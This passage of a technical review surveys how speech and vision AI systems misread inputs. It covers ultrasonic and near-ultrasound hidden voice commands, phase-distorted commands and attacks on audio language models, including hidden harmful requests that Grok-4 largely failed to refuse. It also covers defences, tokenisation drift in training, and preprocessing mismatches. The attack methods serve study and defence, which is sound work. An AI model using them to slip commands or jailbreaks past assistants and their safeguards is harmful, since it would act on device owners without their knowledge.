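DolphinAttack used the squared term in 2017 to give voice assistants silent commands. Since then, researchers have mainly tried to increase the distance. More power helps, but loudspeakers distort sound too, and at high power part of the command becomes audible. LipRead avoided this by dividing the command's frequencies among 61 loudspeakers. Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, compare several such systems with their own, MetaAttack:

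| System | Loudspeakers | Range | External power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, portable version | 1 | 0.27 m | No |
| BackDoor | 18 | 3.5 m | Yes |
| LipRead | 61 | 7.62 m | Yes |
| DolphinAttack, later long-range version | 40 | 19.8 m | Yes |
| MetaAttack | 12 | 8.85 m | No |

These ranges are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the target device and on how often an attack must succeed. The long-range DolphinAttack reached 19.8 metres with an iPhone X but only 10 metres with an iPhone SE. Liu and colleagues give a range of 1.75 metres for the original DolphinAttack, probably using different equipment from that of the portable version in the table.

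MetaAttack uses ultrasound to send voice commands that people cannot hear, and its equipment fits in a small travel bag. A 3D-printed structure in front of the loudspeakers blocks the audible part of the sound and concentrates the ultrasound. Ning and colleagues tested it on twelve commercial phones and smart speakers, with Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants. On average, 76% of attempts succeeded at 8.85 metres. Because nobody hears the commands, an attacker can repeat them. When the researchers sent each command five times, the whole attack worked in 47 of 50 runs. They assumed that the owner was not using the device and that the attacker could imitate the owner's voice.

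Ultrasound in air is easy to block, so other researchers send it through furniture. Liu and colleagues attached a small vibrating element to the underside of a table with a phone on it. In a solid, different frequencies travel at different speeds, which distorts the command over longer distances. Their system estimates the distance to the phone from the sound of someone putting it down, and adjusts the command to compensate.

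They tested six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Samsung Galaxy S24. The median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack, an earlier method that does not correct the smearing. Half of the commands worked at 158 centimetres on a wooden table and at 113 centimetres on fibreboard. The success rate fell from 84% through a 10-millimetre board to about 33% through a 20-millimetre board. Objects on the table blocked DolphinAttack but made little difference to the attacks through the table.

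Both studies tested real phones with their built-in assistants, but in situations the researchers set up. The results show that products on sale were vulnerable, but they are not evidence that criminals use the method.

### Near-ultrasound and language models

Most early attacks needed special ultrasonic equipment. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits NUIT, a 2023 attack, with moving the signal down to frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. A laptop or smart speaker near the victim can then play the command, or an attacker can hide it in a video's soundtrack.

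Ling and colleagues extended this to language models that people talk to. Earlier methods suited short commands, because the microphone and the room distorted anything longer. The researchers measured this distortion on several devices and altered the signal in advance to cancel it. With recorded noise from an office, a park, a restaurant and a street, the word error rate was between 2.1% and 4.3%.

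They also tested whether people could hear the signal. In five background settings, 32 listeners sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and compared a recording with two labelled examples, only one of which contained the hidden speech. They matched it correctly between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. This is good evidence that adults cannot hear the signal in those conditions, but the youngest listener was 21, and children can often hear higher frequencies.

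The hidden speech contained requests for harmful content, and Grok-4 did not refuse 78% of them at 1 metre and 76% at 4 metres. The rate depended heavily on the wording, falling to 17.8% when the researchers removed the template that structured the requests. The word error rate is therefore better evidence of how accurately ultrasound can deliver speech, whereas the 78% mostly measures how well Grok-4 resisted the wording.

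Ling and colleagues ran their tests in a controlled laboratory with consumer loudspeakers and recording devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro. Their targets included commercial models and two models that process sound directly, without a transcript. The tests are weaker evidence about finished products, which may add a wake word, noise suppression or a check of the speaker's voice. Even so, the danger is greater for language models, which can act on long, freely worded instructions, than for older assistants with a few fixed commands.

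### Noise that a recogniser can transcribe

The second mechanism uses ordinary audible sound and works even with a perfect microphone. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) exploited the loss of information during feature extraction. The recogniser's energy measurements for each frame leave out phase, which describes how the waves line up in time, so many different sounds produce the same measurements.

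Reversing the order of the samples in a frame, whatever its length, does not change the features extracted from it. For example, a frame with samples 3 and 1 has two frequency components, the sum of the samples, which is 4, and their difference, which is 2. In reverse order, the samples are 1 and 3, so the sum is still 4 but the difference is −2. Feature extraction keeps only the size of each component, so both frames give 4 and 2.

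Abdullah and colleagues reversed very short stretches of recorded commands, which left the frequencies similar but made the sound jagged and hard to understand. The stretches did not have to line up with the recogniser's frames. The researchers also tried changing the phase at random, speeding up the speech, and adding high-pitched tones that distract listeners but that a recogniser filters out.

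The researchers produced about 20,000 distorted samples that recognisers still transcribed correctly. They had no access to the models' internals and usually needed fewer than ten queries to find a working sample for a commercial service. They tested two Microsoft services that identify speakers and ten speech recognisers, including those of Google, IBM and Microsoft's Bing. The study reports that when the sound was submitted as a file, at least one distorted version of every phrase worked on every system, although heavily distorted versions often failed.

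The researchers then played samples through a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot away and passed the recordings to seven of the recognisers. Three transcribed every sample they were given, and another three transcribed two or three out of four. The seventh, a version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi, failed on all the first samples but transcribed every one of a less distorted set. The researchers tested transcription services in a conference room and deliberately left out wake words, so the study does not show that a smart speaker would have acted on the commands.

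Abdullah and colleagues used published research on hearing to predict which distortions would be hardest to understand, then listened to some samples themselves. They did not test what other people heard, arguing that a small study of their own would only add anecdotes. They also criticised an earlier study's use of online participants to transcribe its attack sounds, because the participants' hearing, first language and equipment varied.

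This is a weak reason for not testing listeners. The attack works only if the recogniser understands a command that the listener does not, and the researchers measured only the recogniser. A sentence is easier to make out in noise when the listener already knows what it says, so the researchers may have found their samples clearer than a stranger would. A controlled test like the one Ling and colleagues ran would have shown whether other people could understand the samples.

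It is also uncertain how far the method extends to newer models. Whisper should have the same weakness in principle, because its mel spectrogram also discards phase. Abdullah and colleagues also fooled Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they describe as having no fixed signal processing, but elsewhere they say that it works from spectrograms. Their success against DeepSpeech is therefore weak evidence about models that take in the raw waveform.

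Attacks on feature extraction depend less on the particular model than adversarial examples do. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, found that sounds optimised against one recogniser almost never fooled another. They usually failed even against a second copy of the same recogniser, trained on the same data with the same settings. Attacks on the front end avoid this problem because many recognisers use similar front ends.

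### Aliasing and compression

Audio software can also turn high-pitched noise into speech when it lowers a recording's sample rate. If a program converts a recording from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000 by keeping every third sample, a tone at 15,000 hertz is too high for the new rate and comes out at 1,000 hertz. Speech that had been shifted into the upper frequencies could move back down in the same way, but someone who played the original file would hear only a high-pitched hiss or chirping.

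A low-pass filter before the reduction prevents this, as anti-aliasing does for pictures, and speech software commonly includes one. The filter does not stop the ultrasonic attacks, because the microphone has already turned the ultrasound into audible frequencies. The abstract of Trail of Bits' 2025 Black Hat Europe talk lists "audio transformations" among the preprocessing steps that could carry prompt injections. But the products it names are those from the image attack, so the abstract is not evidence that the audio version works on them.

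Some developers compress incoming sound to remove small malicious changes. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, designed an attack to survive this compression. They compute the changes using a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound and then reconstructs it. Compression, like shrinking a picture, is a doubtful defence because an attacker can put the message in the details it keeps.

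### Filtering and detection

The most direct defence against ultrasonic commands is to block ultrasound before it reaches the microphone's amplifier. Speech recognisers don't need those frequencies, so blocking them should not reduce accuracy. According to *METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025), this is hard to do on existing devices because microphones are usually sealed chips whose circuits vary, and an external electronic filter needs its own sensor and power supply.

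Three researchers 3D-printed a small microphone cover that needs no power and blocks frequencies from 16,000 to 40,000 hertz. In controlled tests on nine devices, it stopped three inaudible attacks in every trial within the distances at which earlier studies had found them effective. Two of the researchers also worked on MetaAttack, so an independent test would be useful. Manufacturers could build such a filter into new devices, which is more realistic than expecting customers to attach one.

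Software can instead look for signs that a command arrived as ultrasound, such as leftover high frequencies that rise and fall with the recovered speech. But Ling and colleagues found that only one of their three recording devices, the Redmi Note 12, kept the frequencies that such a detector needs. The other two, including the iPhone, filtered them out. Liu and colleagues point out that detection may also come too late, after the assistant has carried out the command.

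Liu and colleagues propose having the phone play a quiet ultrasonic signal, which mixes with the attacker's signal in the microphone and garbles the recovered command. This jamming blocked more than 98% of three kinds of attack from 50 centimetres away, and the owner's spoken commands still worked. It needs no new hardware, but the phone has to keep its loudspeaker running. A filter is simpler and leaves an attacker fewer ways around it.

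None of these measures stops audible noise that the recogniser transcribes as speech. Voice activity detection doesn't help either, because an older detector found the speech in all 36 noisy samples that Abdullah and colleagues tried in 2019. They also doubt that training the recogniser to be more robust would work, because the features it receives from the noise are almost the same as those from a genuine command.

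### Voice checks and confirmation

Checking the speaker's voice would have stopped many of the accidental activations described earlier, but it protects much less against an attacker who has a recording of the owner. In the 2019 study, both Microsoft services matched the distorted recordings to the original speakers. Liu and colleagues' system needs only about five seconds of speech to imitate the owner's voice.

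Liveness detection is meant to distinguish a person in the room from a loudspeaker. *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), classes it as a defence for the whole system because it does not depend on how the attacker disguised the command. One method looks for very low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and most voices do not. It may sometimes reject the real owner, so it suits payments better than requests for the weather.

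Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions helps here as it does with pictures, but a spoken "yes" is not enough because an attacker who can deliver the command can also deliver the answer. An audible question may not alert the owner, since MetaAttack turns down the device's volume before giving the main command. The confirmation should appear on a screen and require a touch, and a smart speaker without a screen could send it to the owner's phone. This makes voice control less convenient for someone who is driving or cannot use their hands, but it works against both ultrasound and disguised noise.

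## What goes wrong when two components read the same input differently?

Two programs in one system can read the same input differently even when nobody has hidden anything in it. Suppose a customer sends a chatbot a photograph of her bill and a question about it. A filter scans both for harmful content, and a cache checks whether the system has processed the picture before. The serving software writes the conversation into the chat template and runs the model, and a log stores the exchange. Months later, the developer's training code may use that log to improve the next model. Different teams often wrote these programs, and each program splits text and decodes pictures by its own rules.

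The harm comes when one program approves or identifies an input and another acts on a different reading of it. Kaminsky and colleagues found a flaw in which a certificate authority approved one site name and the browser trusted another. Similarly, if a safety filter segments or normalises text differently from the model, it may judge an input other than the one the model receives. If a log stores only text, people reading it can't tell which tokens the model received.

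### Text that comes back as different tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training code makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad ones less probable. The calculation is correct only for the tokens the model produced.

Models usually produce canonical tokens, but not always. Suppose a model with the toy tokeniser from the second section writes "lower" as lo, w, er. The serving software decodes this into text, and the training code encodes the text again as low, er. The word and its score are the same, but the training now rewards the token "low", which the model never produced. vLLM's October 2025 post *No More Retokenization Drift* named this fault. In its example, a model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, and the training code re-encodes it as HAV and ING.

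The fault mainly affects agents, because most agent programs communicate with the model through an interface that used to return only text. Two other causes change the text as well as the tokens. First, software parses a model's tool call into a data structure and later writes it out again for the next prompt. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model wrote a call without spaces after its commas and colons, and the software added them. Second, some parsers correct invalid JSON, so training never penalises the model for the mistake.

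Chat templates can also cause a mismatch between serving and training. The serving and training software may use different templates for the same model, and some templates delete text. Qwen3's default template drops any reasoning that the model wrote before the latest user message. Some agent programs deliver the output of a command as a user message, so the template drops more of the reasoning with each new output. If the training code works from the final transcript, it evaluates the model's earlier actions without the reasoning that led to them.

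Two components have more chances to read the same input differently during a long task. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent that can make more than 300 tool calls in a single task. The agent program stores each message as parsed text and rebuilds the whole conversation before every turn. If rebuilding changes one token, the context of every later token changes too.

### How much the drift matters

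The most direct evidence of harm comes from *AT²PO* (2026), which compared training Qwen3-4B on the original tokens with training it on re-encoded text. Training on re-encoded text was unstable, which the paper attributed mainly to retokenisation drift. But passing on the original tokens also prevents changes in spacing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the same text differently.

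*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured how far a single training update moved when some tokens were split in two but the text and scores stayed the same. Dong and Qin divided the distance between the original and re-tokenised updates by their average length, then compared the result with the same measure for an update on a different batch of examples. A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the tokens disturbed the update as much as changing the data. For a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 gave a ratio of 0.556, and splitting about a third of them gave 0.945. The disturbances also partly pointed in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up during training instead of cancelling out.

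Drift is much rarer than this in practice. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the answers of four models, at most 5.2% of the answers and 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting. The highest rates came from the smallest model on school mathematics problems. In every other setting, at most 0.39% of answers changed. Most of the changes also merged tokens, whereas the experiment split them. The ratio of 0.556 therefore shows how sensitive training is to changed tokens, but gives little indication of the damage in a typical system.

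Dong and Qin also ran 18 pairs of complete training runs. In one run of each pair, they split a tenth of the tokens, at least 125 times the rate they found in practice. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Under their registered plan, which left out two pairs, the advantage was clearer, at 2.9 points. But the run with the original tokens did badly in the excluded pairs, so leaving them out favours that side, and Dong and Qin rightly give more weight to the full set.

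Splitting the same text differently therefore probably matters less than the developers' warnings suggest. Changes to the text itself are more likely to cause trouble. In test cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying the chat template preserved the text in only two of six conversations, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. These cases show that the fault is easy to produce, but not how often it occurs.

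### Passing tokens instead of text

The obvious remedy is for the serving software to return the token numbers along with the text. vLLM has offered this option since version 0.10.2, and *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that keeps token numbers as its main record throughout. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the method to the rule that software should never re-encode tokens it has decoded. The program still decodes the model's reply to check for a tool call, but it does not put that text back into the prompt. It encodes only the tool's result and adds it to the stored tokens.

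This requires access to the tokens, but *Polar* (2026) points out that providers' interfaces may return only text, parsed tool calls or a stream of events. Agents also rewrite their own history. A coding agent running out of context space may replace dozens of turns with a short summary, so the model no longer receives the tokens it produced. Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows, which may be only a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

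Passing tokens carelessly can also create the fault it is meant to remove. Suppose an agent program sends the model a re-encoded version of the model's previous reply, and the model responds to that version. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that some training frameworks then replace the re-encoded part with the tokens the model originally produced. The training code therefore evaluates the model's next reply against a prompt the model never received.

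One training framework joins two calls into a single training example only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new example. The training code then has to process the shared part of the conversation again, which takes extra computation. When the framework was used to train a coding agent, only 36% of attempts remained a single example, partly because the agent also summarised its history and started other agents. The extra computation is worthwhile because a record of what each call actually received is the only safe basis for training.

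Even with identical tokens, the serving and training software can calculate different probabilities. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to differences in implementation. The model in *T1* is especially sensitive because each of its layers has 256 small networks, called experts, and selects eight for every token. A small rounding difference can change the selection. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore stored the choice of experts as well as the tokens, and the average gap between the two programs' log probabilities fell from 0.021 to 0.013. They report only the combined effect of both measures, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from passing tokens. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a stricter solution on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, in which the two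 programs' calculations match to the last bit.

### Wrong templates and splitting rules

Template differences also affect people who only use a model. According to vLLM's post on drift, vLLM came with several chat templates for a single Llama model, while Hugging Face had one. A model trained with one template may be served with another. Splitting rules can also be wrong. In April 2024, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, corrected how it split text for Llama 3 because it did not follow the rule in Meta's tokeniser.

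Some mismatches involve a single token. Qwen3 stops generating at the marker that ends its turn, but its template puts a line break after that marker. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by producing the marker that opens the next turn, and the agent program may then insert a turn from a different speaker than the marker indicates. LMSYS's training framework adds the missing line break and replaces the wrong marker.

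These faults are easy to miss because they rarely raise an error. A tokeniser accepts any string, so the model still answers, perhaps a little worse. The missing silence thresholds in vLLM's version of Whisper are similarly easy to miss.

### Pictures prepared by different software

*SysNoise* (2023) measured the same problem for pictures by training image classifiers with one set of software and testing them with others. A JPEG file stores a picture as the strengths of wave patterns, which a decoder converts back into pixels. Some libraries approximate this calculation to save time, so the same file comes out with slightly different pixel values. The differences between resizing methods were larger than those between decoders.

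The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a standard classifier and for a very small one meant for cheap devices:

| Change after training | ResNet-50 (76.39% before) | MCUNet (63.40% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Different decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Different resizing, average | 0.75 | 4.02 |
| Different resizing, worst case | 1.69 | 9.31 |
| Different colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.20 |
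| All tested changes together | 3.95 | 9.97 |

The last row also includes changes outside the front end, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely. This matters even more for the study's largest drop, 10.67 points for a program that locates objects in pictures. Changing the decoder lowered its score by 0.02 points and changing the resizing lowered it by 1.12 on average, so most of the drop came from other changes. Still, the losses from preprocessing are not trivial. ResNet-101 has twice as many layers as ResNet-50 but was only 1.71 points more accurate, and the worst resizing change would cancel nearly all of that gain.

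Newer work shows a much larger effect on programs that detect AI-generated pictures. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) scores each detector by the probability that it ranks a random fake above a random real picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On fakes from one image generator, the same detector scored 0.911 when pictures were resized to 512 pixels and 0.528 at their original size. On fakes from Midjourney, however, resizing lowered the score by 0.155. A developer who copies such a detector without its preprocessing may therefore have one that does not work.

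Cameras and phones add further differences before any of this software runs. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 14 to 17% of images received different labels on different mobile devices, partly because of compression and the phones' own image processing. It argues that developers should treat the input pipeline as part of the model they deploy. That seems right, because an accuracy figure measures the pipeline and the model together.

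### One shared preprocessing step

The simplest way to keep preprocessing consistent is to release the preprocessing code with the model and use the same version for training, testing and serving. This works well on a company's own servers but is harder on phones and industrial cameras, where the hardware may decode images differently.

For those devices, *SysNoise* suggests choosing the decoder or resizing method at random during training. A ResNet-50 model trained only with the Pillow library's decoder scored 76.4% with that decoder and 75.3% with FFmpeg's. With mixed training, the scores were 76.5% and 76.4%. Similarly, a model trained only with Pillow's bilinear resizing fell from 76.6% to 72.2% when the software switched to nearest neighbour, while a model trained with a mix of resizing methods stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% with every method tested. This remedy takes little extra work,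 but it only covers the software that the developer included in training.

Components that share a preprocessing step also can't distinguish inputs that the step makes identical. Suppose a front end shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. Two pixels with brightness 100 and 200 average to 150, and so do two pixels that are both 150. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) uses this kind of overlap to construct pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but reach a vision-language model as exactly the same numbers. Whether the construction works depends on the resizing method, and a developer can check this without access to the model.

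If a front end turns two different pictures into the same input, a model cannot tell them apart, however much it reasons. A second model that checks the first model's answer cannot either, if it receives the picture through the same front end. Developers should therefore give the checker a more detailed version of the picture, such as an enlarged crop of the original, and record exactly what each model received. The two models will then receive different inputs again, but the developer has chosen the difference and can take it into account.

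### Two pictures with one cache entry

A cache saves work by recognising inputs that the system has already processed, using a short code called a hash to identify each one. Until 2025, vLLM calculated the hash from a picture's pixel data without its width and height. Pictures of 30 by 100 and 100 by 30 pixels could therefore have the same hash, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025).

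For example, six pixels in the order black, black, white, white, black, black form a white stripe between two black ones if arranged in rows of two, but a black rectangle with white pixels in two opposite corners if arranged in rows of three. The model would receive two different pictures, but the cache would treat them as the same one. Pictures that store their colours in a separate palette had a similar problem, because the code left out the palette.

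If two different pictures have the same code, the server could reuse the wrong picture's data and give a strange answer. The advisory also warns that someone could deliberately make pictures with different meanings and the same code, and that data could leak. It describes these as possible consequences and does not report an attack. It rates the severity at 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attack would be difficult. The fault also affected video, but not audio, because the software stored audio as a simple list of numbers with no shape to lose.

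vLLM fixed the fault in version 0.9.0. MITRE's record of the same name (2025) classes it as an incomplete comparison with missing factors, which is a good description of the general problem. A cache has to take into account everything that can change what the model receives, including the preprocessing settings if they can vary between requests.

### Should software tolerate mistakes?

Many of these faults stay hidden because software silently accepts or repairs whatever it receives. Internet engineers have argued about this practice since around 1980, when Jon Postel, an editor of many early internet standards, advised that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept.

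He had good reasons. Different groups were writing network software from specifications that were sometimes incomplete, and their machines could not have communicated if each had rejected every deviation. The web later benefited from the same tolerance. Browsers displayed badly written pages as well as they could, so people with no training could publish pages. XHTML, a stricter format, required browsers to stop at the first error, and it never replaced ordinary HTML. People who see an error message instead of a page are likely to blame the browser.

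The argument against tolerance is that every program tolerates mistakes in its own way. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) wanted programs to define precisely what input they accept as valid. RFC 9413 (Internet Architecture Board, 2023) describes how tolerance causes more trouble over time. If receivers accept a faulty message, its sender has no reason to correct it. Other developers then have to accept the same fault to remain compatible, and eventually the rules programs follow differ from the written ones. Similarly, when tool-call parsers repair a model's invalid JSON, the model never learns to stop producing it.

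The modern HTML standard avoids this problem by specifying what a browser should do with a badly written page, so different browsers can tolerate the same mistakes and still produce the same result. A tokeniser also gives the same result in every program, as long as they all use the same version.

It is sensible to tolerate mistakes in what people write but be strict about what programs exchange. There is no good reason for a server to guess which template a model needs or how wide a picture is. Repeating strict checks in every component does take time, however. At LangSec's 2026 workshop, Brady and Smith presented a method that finds where a program has changed a value since its last check, so the program has to recheck the value only there.

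### Testing programs against each other

Sassaman and colleagues proposed comparing parsers as an attack technique. Developers can use an automated version, called differential testing, to find disagreements before attackers do. It doesn't require a specification, because if two programs that should agree do not, at least one of them needs attention.

PickleFuzzer, which Applegate and Kellas presented at the same workshop, applied this to pickle, a Python file format that developers often use to save machine-learning models. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when somebody opens it, so websites that host models scan the files first. Python includes three programs for reading the format, and no specification settles which is right. PickleFuzzer generated files from a grammar, gave them to all three programs, and compared the resulting errors and changes in the programs' internal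 state.

*Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025) reports 14 new discrepancies in how components read a widely used file format. Four were serious enough for an attacker to get a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face. The problem has the same structure as the certificate flaw. The work also presents an automated method for finding such differences and a survey of the programming habits that cause them.

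AI front ends can use much simpler tests. Hugging Face wrote a twelve-line test that builds a short conversation with and without a tool result and checks that adding the result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Of 19 model families, 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its template adds an empty reasoning block to the model's last turn and removes it once a tool result follows. A one-line change fixes this. The test uses one artificial conversation, so a pass does not guarantee that longer conversations will work.

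LMSYS runs a broader test that compares the stored tokens with a fresh version built from the messages. Requiring identical tokens would cause false alarms whenever the model had split a word unusually, so the test compares the structural markers first and then the text between them. It logs differences in text the model wrote but fails on any other difference, and a failure blocks the change before it reaches training.

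Differential testing misses mistakes that both programs make, and it finds only the differences that its inputs trigger. A test of vLLM's cache with ordinary photographs would almost certainly have missed the fault, but one that rearranged the same pixels into a different shape would have found it. Developers should include awkward cases, such as sideways photographs, transparent pictures, unusual splits of a word and tool calls with odd spacing, and rerun the tests whenever they update a library or a template.

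## Can a learned recogniser recover what the sender meant?

Two programs can agree on every token of a message and still misread it, because the sender may have mistyped a word or spoken over traffic noise. A learned recogniser can often recover the intended meaning by favouring common messages. The same bias makes it misread unusual requests, and it offers little protection against an attacker.

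### Decoding a noisy signal

Engineers call this problem noisy-channel decoding, after the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The sender has a message m in mind, a channel such as a keyboard or a noisy room distorts it, and the recogniser receives a signal x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a message given the signal is

P(m | x) = P(m) × P(x | m) / P(x).

P(x) is the same for every candidate message m, so the recogniser chooses the m with the largest P(m) × P(x | m). The prior, P(m), is how common the message is, and the likelihood, P(x | m), is how often that message produces the signal x.

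Suppose a bank's voice assistant receives a muffled command that is either "pay the bill" or "delay the bill". Nine in ten customers who give one of these commands want to pay. The probability of producing this sound is 0.2 for someone who says "pay" and 0.6 for someone who says "delay". Multiplying each command's frequency by this probability gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "pay" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "delay". Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.75 that the customer said "pay". The assistant therefore pays the bill, although "delay" is three times as likely as "pay" to produce that sound.

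Out of 1,000 customers, 900 want to pay, and 180 of them produce this sound. The other 100 want to delay, and 60 of them produce it. The assistant chooses "pay" every time, so it is right about all 180 and wrong about all 60. No other rule makes fewer mistakes on this sound, but all its mistakes affect customers with the rarer request. "Delay" would be the better guess if more than a quarter of customers wanted it, so a prior based on each customer's own history could help someone who often delays.

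The likelihoods describe other people's speech, so they can be wrong for a customer who speaks unusually. Suppose the probability that she makes this sound when she says "pay" is only 0.02. The correct scores are then 0.018 for "pay" and 0.06 for "delay", which makes "delay" 77% probable. The assistant still uses the figures for average speakers, so it pays the bill and reports 75% confidence.

Many newer recognisers learn to predict the message directly from examples instead of calculating the two factors separately. *KeySense* (2026) presents a system for typing with all ten fingers on a touchscreen. The system uses a small language model of 77 million parameters, trained on artificial typing errors paired with the intended words, and the paper compares this model with Bayesian methods that work on characters. Such a model still has a prior, because it learns from its training data which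 words are common, but a developer cannot easily inspect that prior or change it for one customer.

Some errors can't be corrected from the signal alone. If two messages are equally likely to produce the same signal, a recogniser can choose between them only by their prior probabilities. A customer who means to type 50 but hits 4 instead of 5 sends 40, which is also a valid amount. Only context, such as an unpaid bill for 50, can suggest that she made a mistake.

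### Learning a format from examples

Noisy-channel decoding assumes that the recogniser knows which messages are possible. Proponents of LangSec want designers to write that down as a grammar, but many formats have no usable one, so researchers have tried to learn grammars from examples. Gold's theorem (1967) limits what a program can learn this way. The learner receives valid strings one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if, after a finite number of examples, it guesses the correct grammar and never changes its guess again. *Machine Learning and Network Intrusion Detection* (Harang, 2017) explains that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Even the simplest rank of formal languages, those that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise, is such a class.

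Suppose valid messages contain only the letter a. One format allows any number of them, and each of the others has a maximum length. A learner trying to identify the format receives a, aa and aaa. If it concludes that any length is valid but the true maximum is three, no further valid example would reveal the mistake, though an example of a message that is too long would. If it instead always assumes that the longest example so far is the maximum, it will never identify the unlimited format.

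Labelled examples of invalid strings make learning possible in principle, though not easy. Harang reports that deciding whether a machine with a given number of states fits a set of valid and invalid examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even learning an approximately correct grammar is at least as hard as factoring certain large numbers, which cryptographers rely on being hard.

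The theorem concerns exact answers, but a language model can be useful without them. *Grammatical Inference and Language Frameworks for LANGSEC* (Wood and Harang, 2015) describes a weaker goal called probably approximately correct learning. The learned grammar may disagree with the true one on a small share ε of strings, and the learner may miss even that target with a small probability δ. But ε is an average over strings drawn from a fixed distribution, and an attacker chooses strings deliberately. If a recogniser misreads one customer message in a million, an attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and succeed every time, so high average accuracy doesn't limit the damage.

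### Early attempts in security

Wood and Harang tried to learn the format of web server requests from about six days of logs at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their program looked for patterns of fixed text with gaps that can hold anything. It could not produce a pattern longer than the shortest example. The shortest request in the logs was a single slash, so a pattern for the whole collection would have been one gap, which accepts every request. They therefore grouped the requests by type and directory.

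One pattern, a fixed address with a gap for the file name, came from a group of 83,199 requests. However, the program ignores all but the shortest requests in each group, so the pattern may not match the others. Wood and Harang assumed that the logs contained no attacks, so the program would have treated any attack as a valid example. They call the results simple and say that the results do not reflect even part of a grammar for web traffic, but they thought such patterns could help flag suspicious requests.

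Walt Woods later used reinforcement learning to infer grammars for data formats, according to LangSec Workshop's *Papers & Slides* (2021). His program learned nested structures in simple formats and found meaningful structure in fragments of PDF files. Michael Robinson instead ran several PDF parsers on each file and used a statistical test on their error messages to identify files that break the format's rules. His method needs samples of both good and bad files, as one would expect from Gold's theorem.

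Harang concluded that machine learning which inspects network traffic for attacks cannot be expected to generalise, even if it performs well on a particular task. That seems too pessimistic about recognisers that only have to be right most of the time, but it is a reasonable warning about a boundary that an attacker can probe, because in theory learning is easier for a learner who can ask questions. Wood and Harang describe an experiment by Michał Zalewski with his testing tool, American Fuzzy Lop. The tool started with a file that contained the word "hello", changed it repeatedly and recorded which parts of an image library ran. It slowly produced files that resembled JPEG pictures, without any description of the format. Anyone who can send inputs to a deployed recogniser and observe the results can explore which inputs it accepts in much the same way.

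### How well language models read misspelt text

A chatbot has to do its best with whatever people type. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, gave models questions in which one word in ten contained a typing error. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. The questions came from four tests, which cover reading, practical knowledge, the continuation of a text, and school mathematics. Average accuracy was as follows:

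| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Longer prompts did not cause the loss, because adding filler words such as "um" made almost no difference. The GPT figures rest on only 100 questions per test, so they are weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse. The size of the loss is also uncertain for the smaller models. Llama's score on the mathematics test fell by 28 points with swapped letters in the main experiment, but by only 1 point in another experiment on 500 questions with the same share of misspelt words. The result must depend heavily on the sample or the prompt.

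In the mathematics test, the most important factor was whether an error fell in a number. Of the questions the models answered correctly in error-free text, they got 77% wrong when swapped characters fell in a number and 33% wrong when they fell elsewhere. This is expected because swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, so even a model that reasons perfectly will answer a different question.

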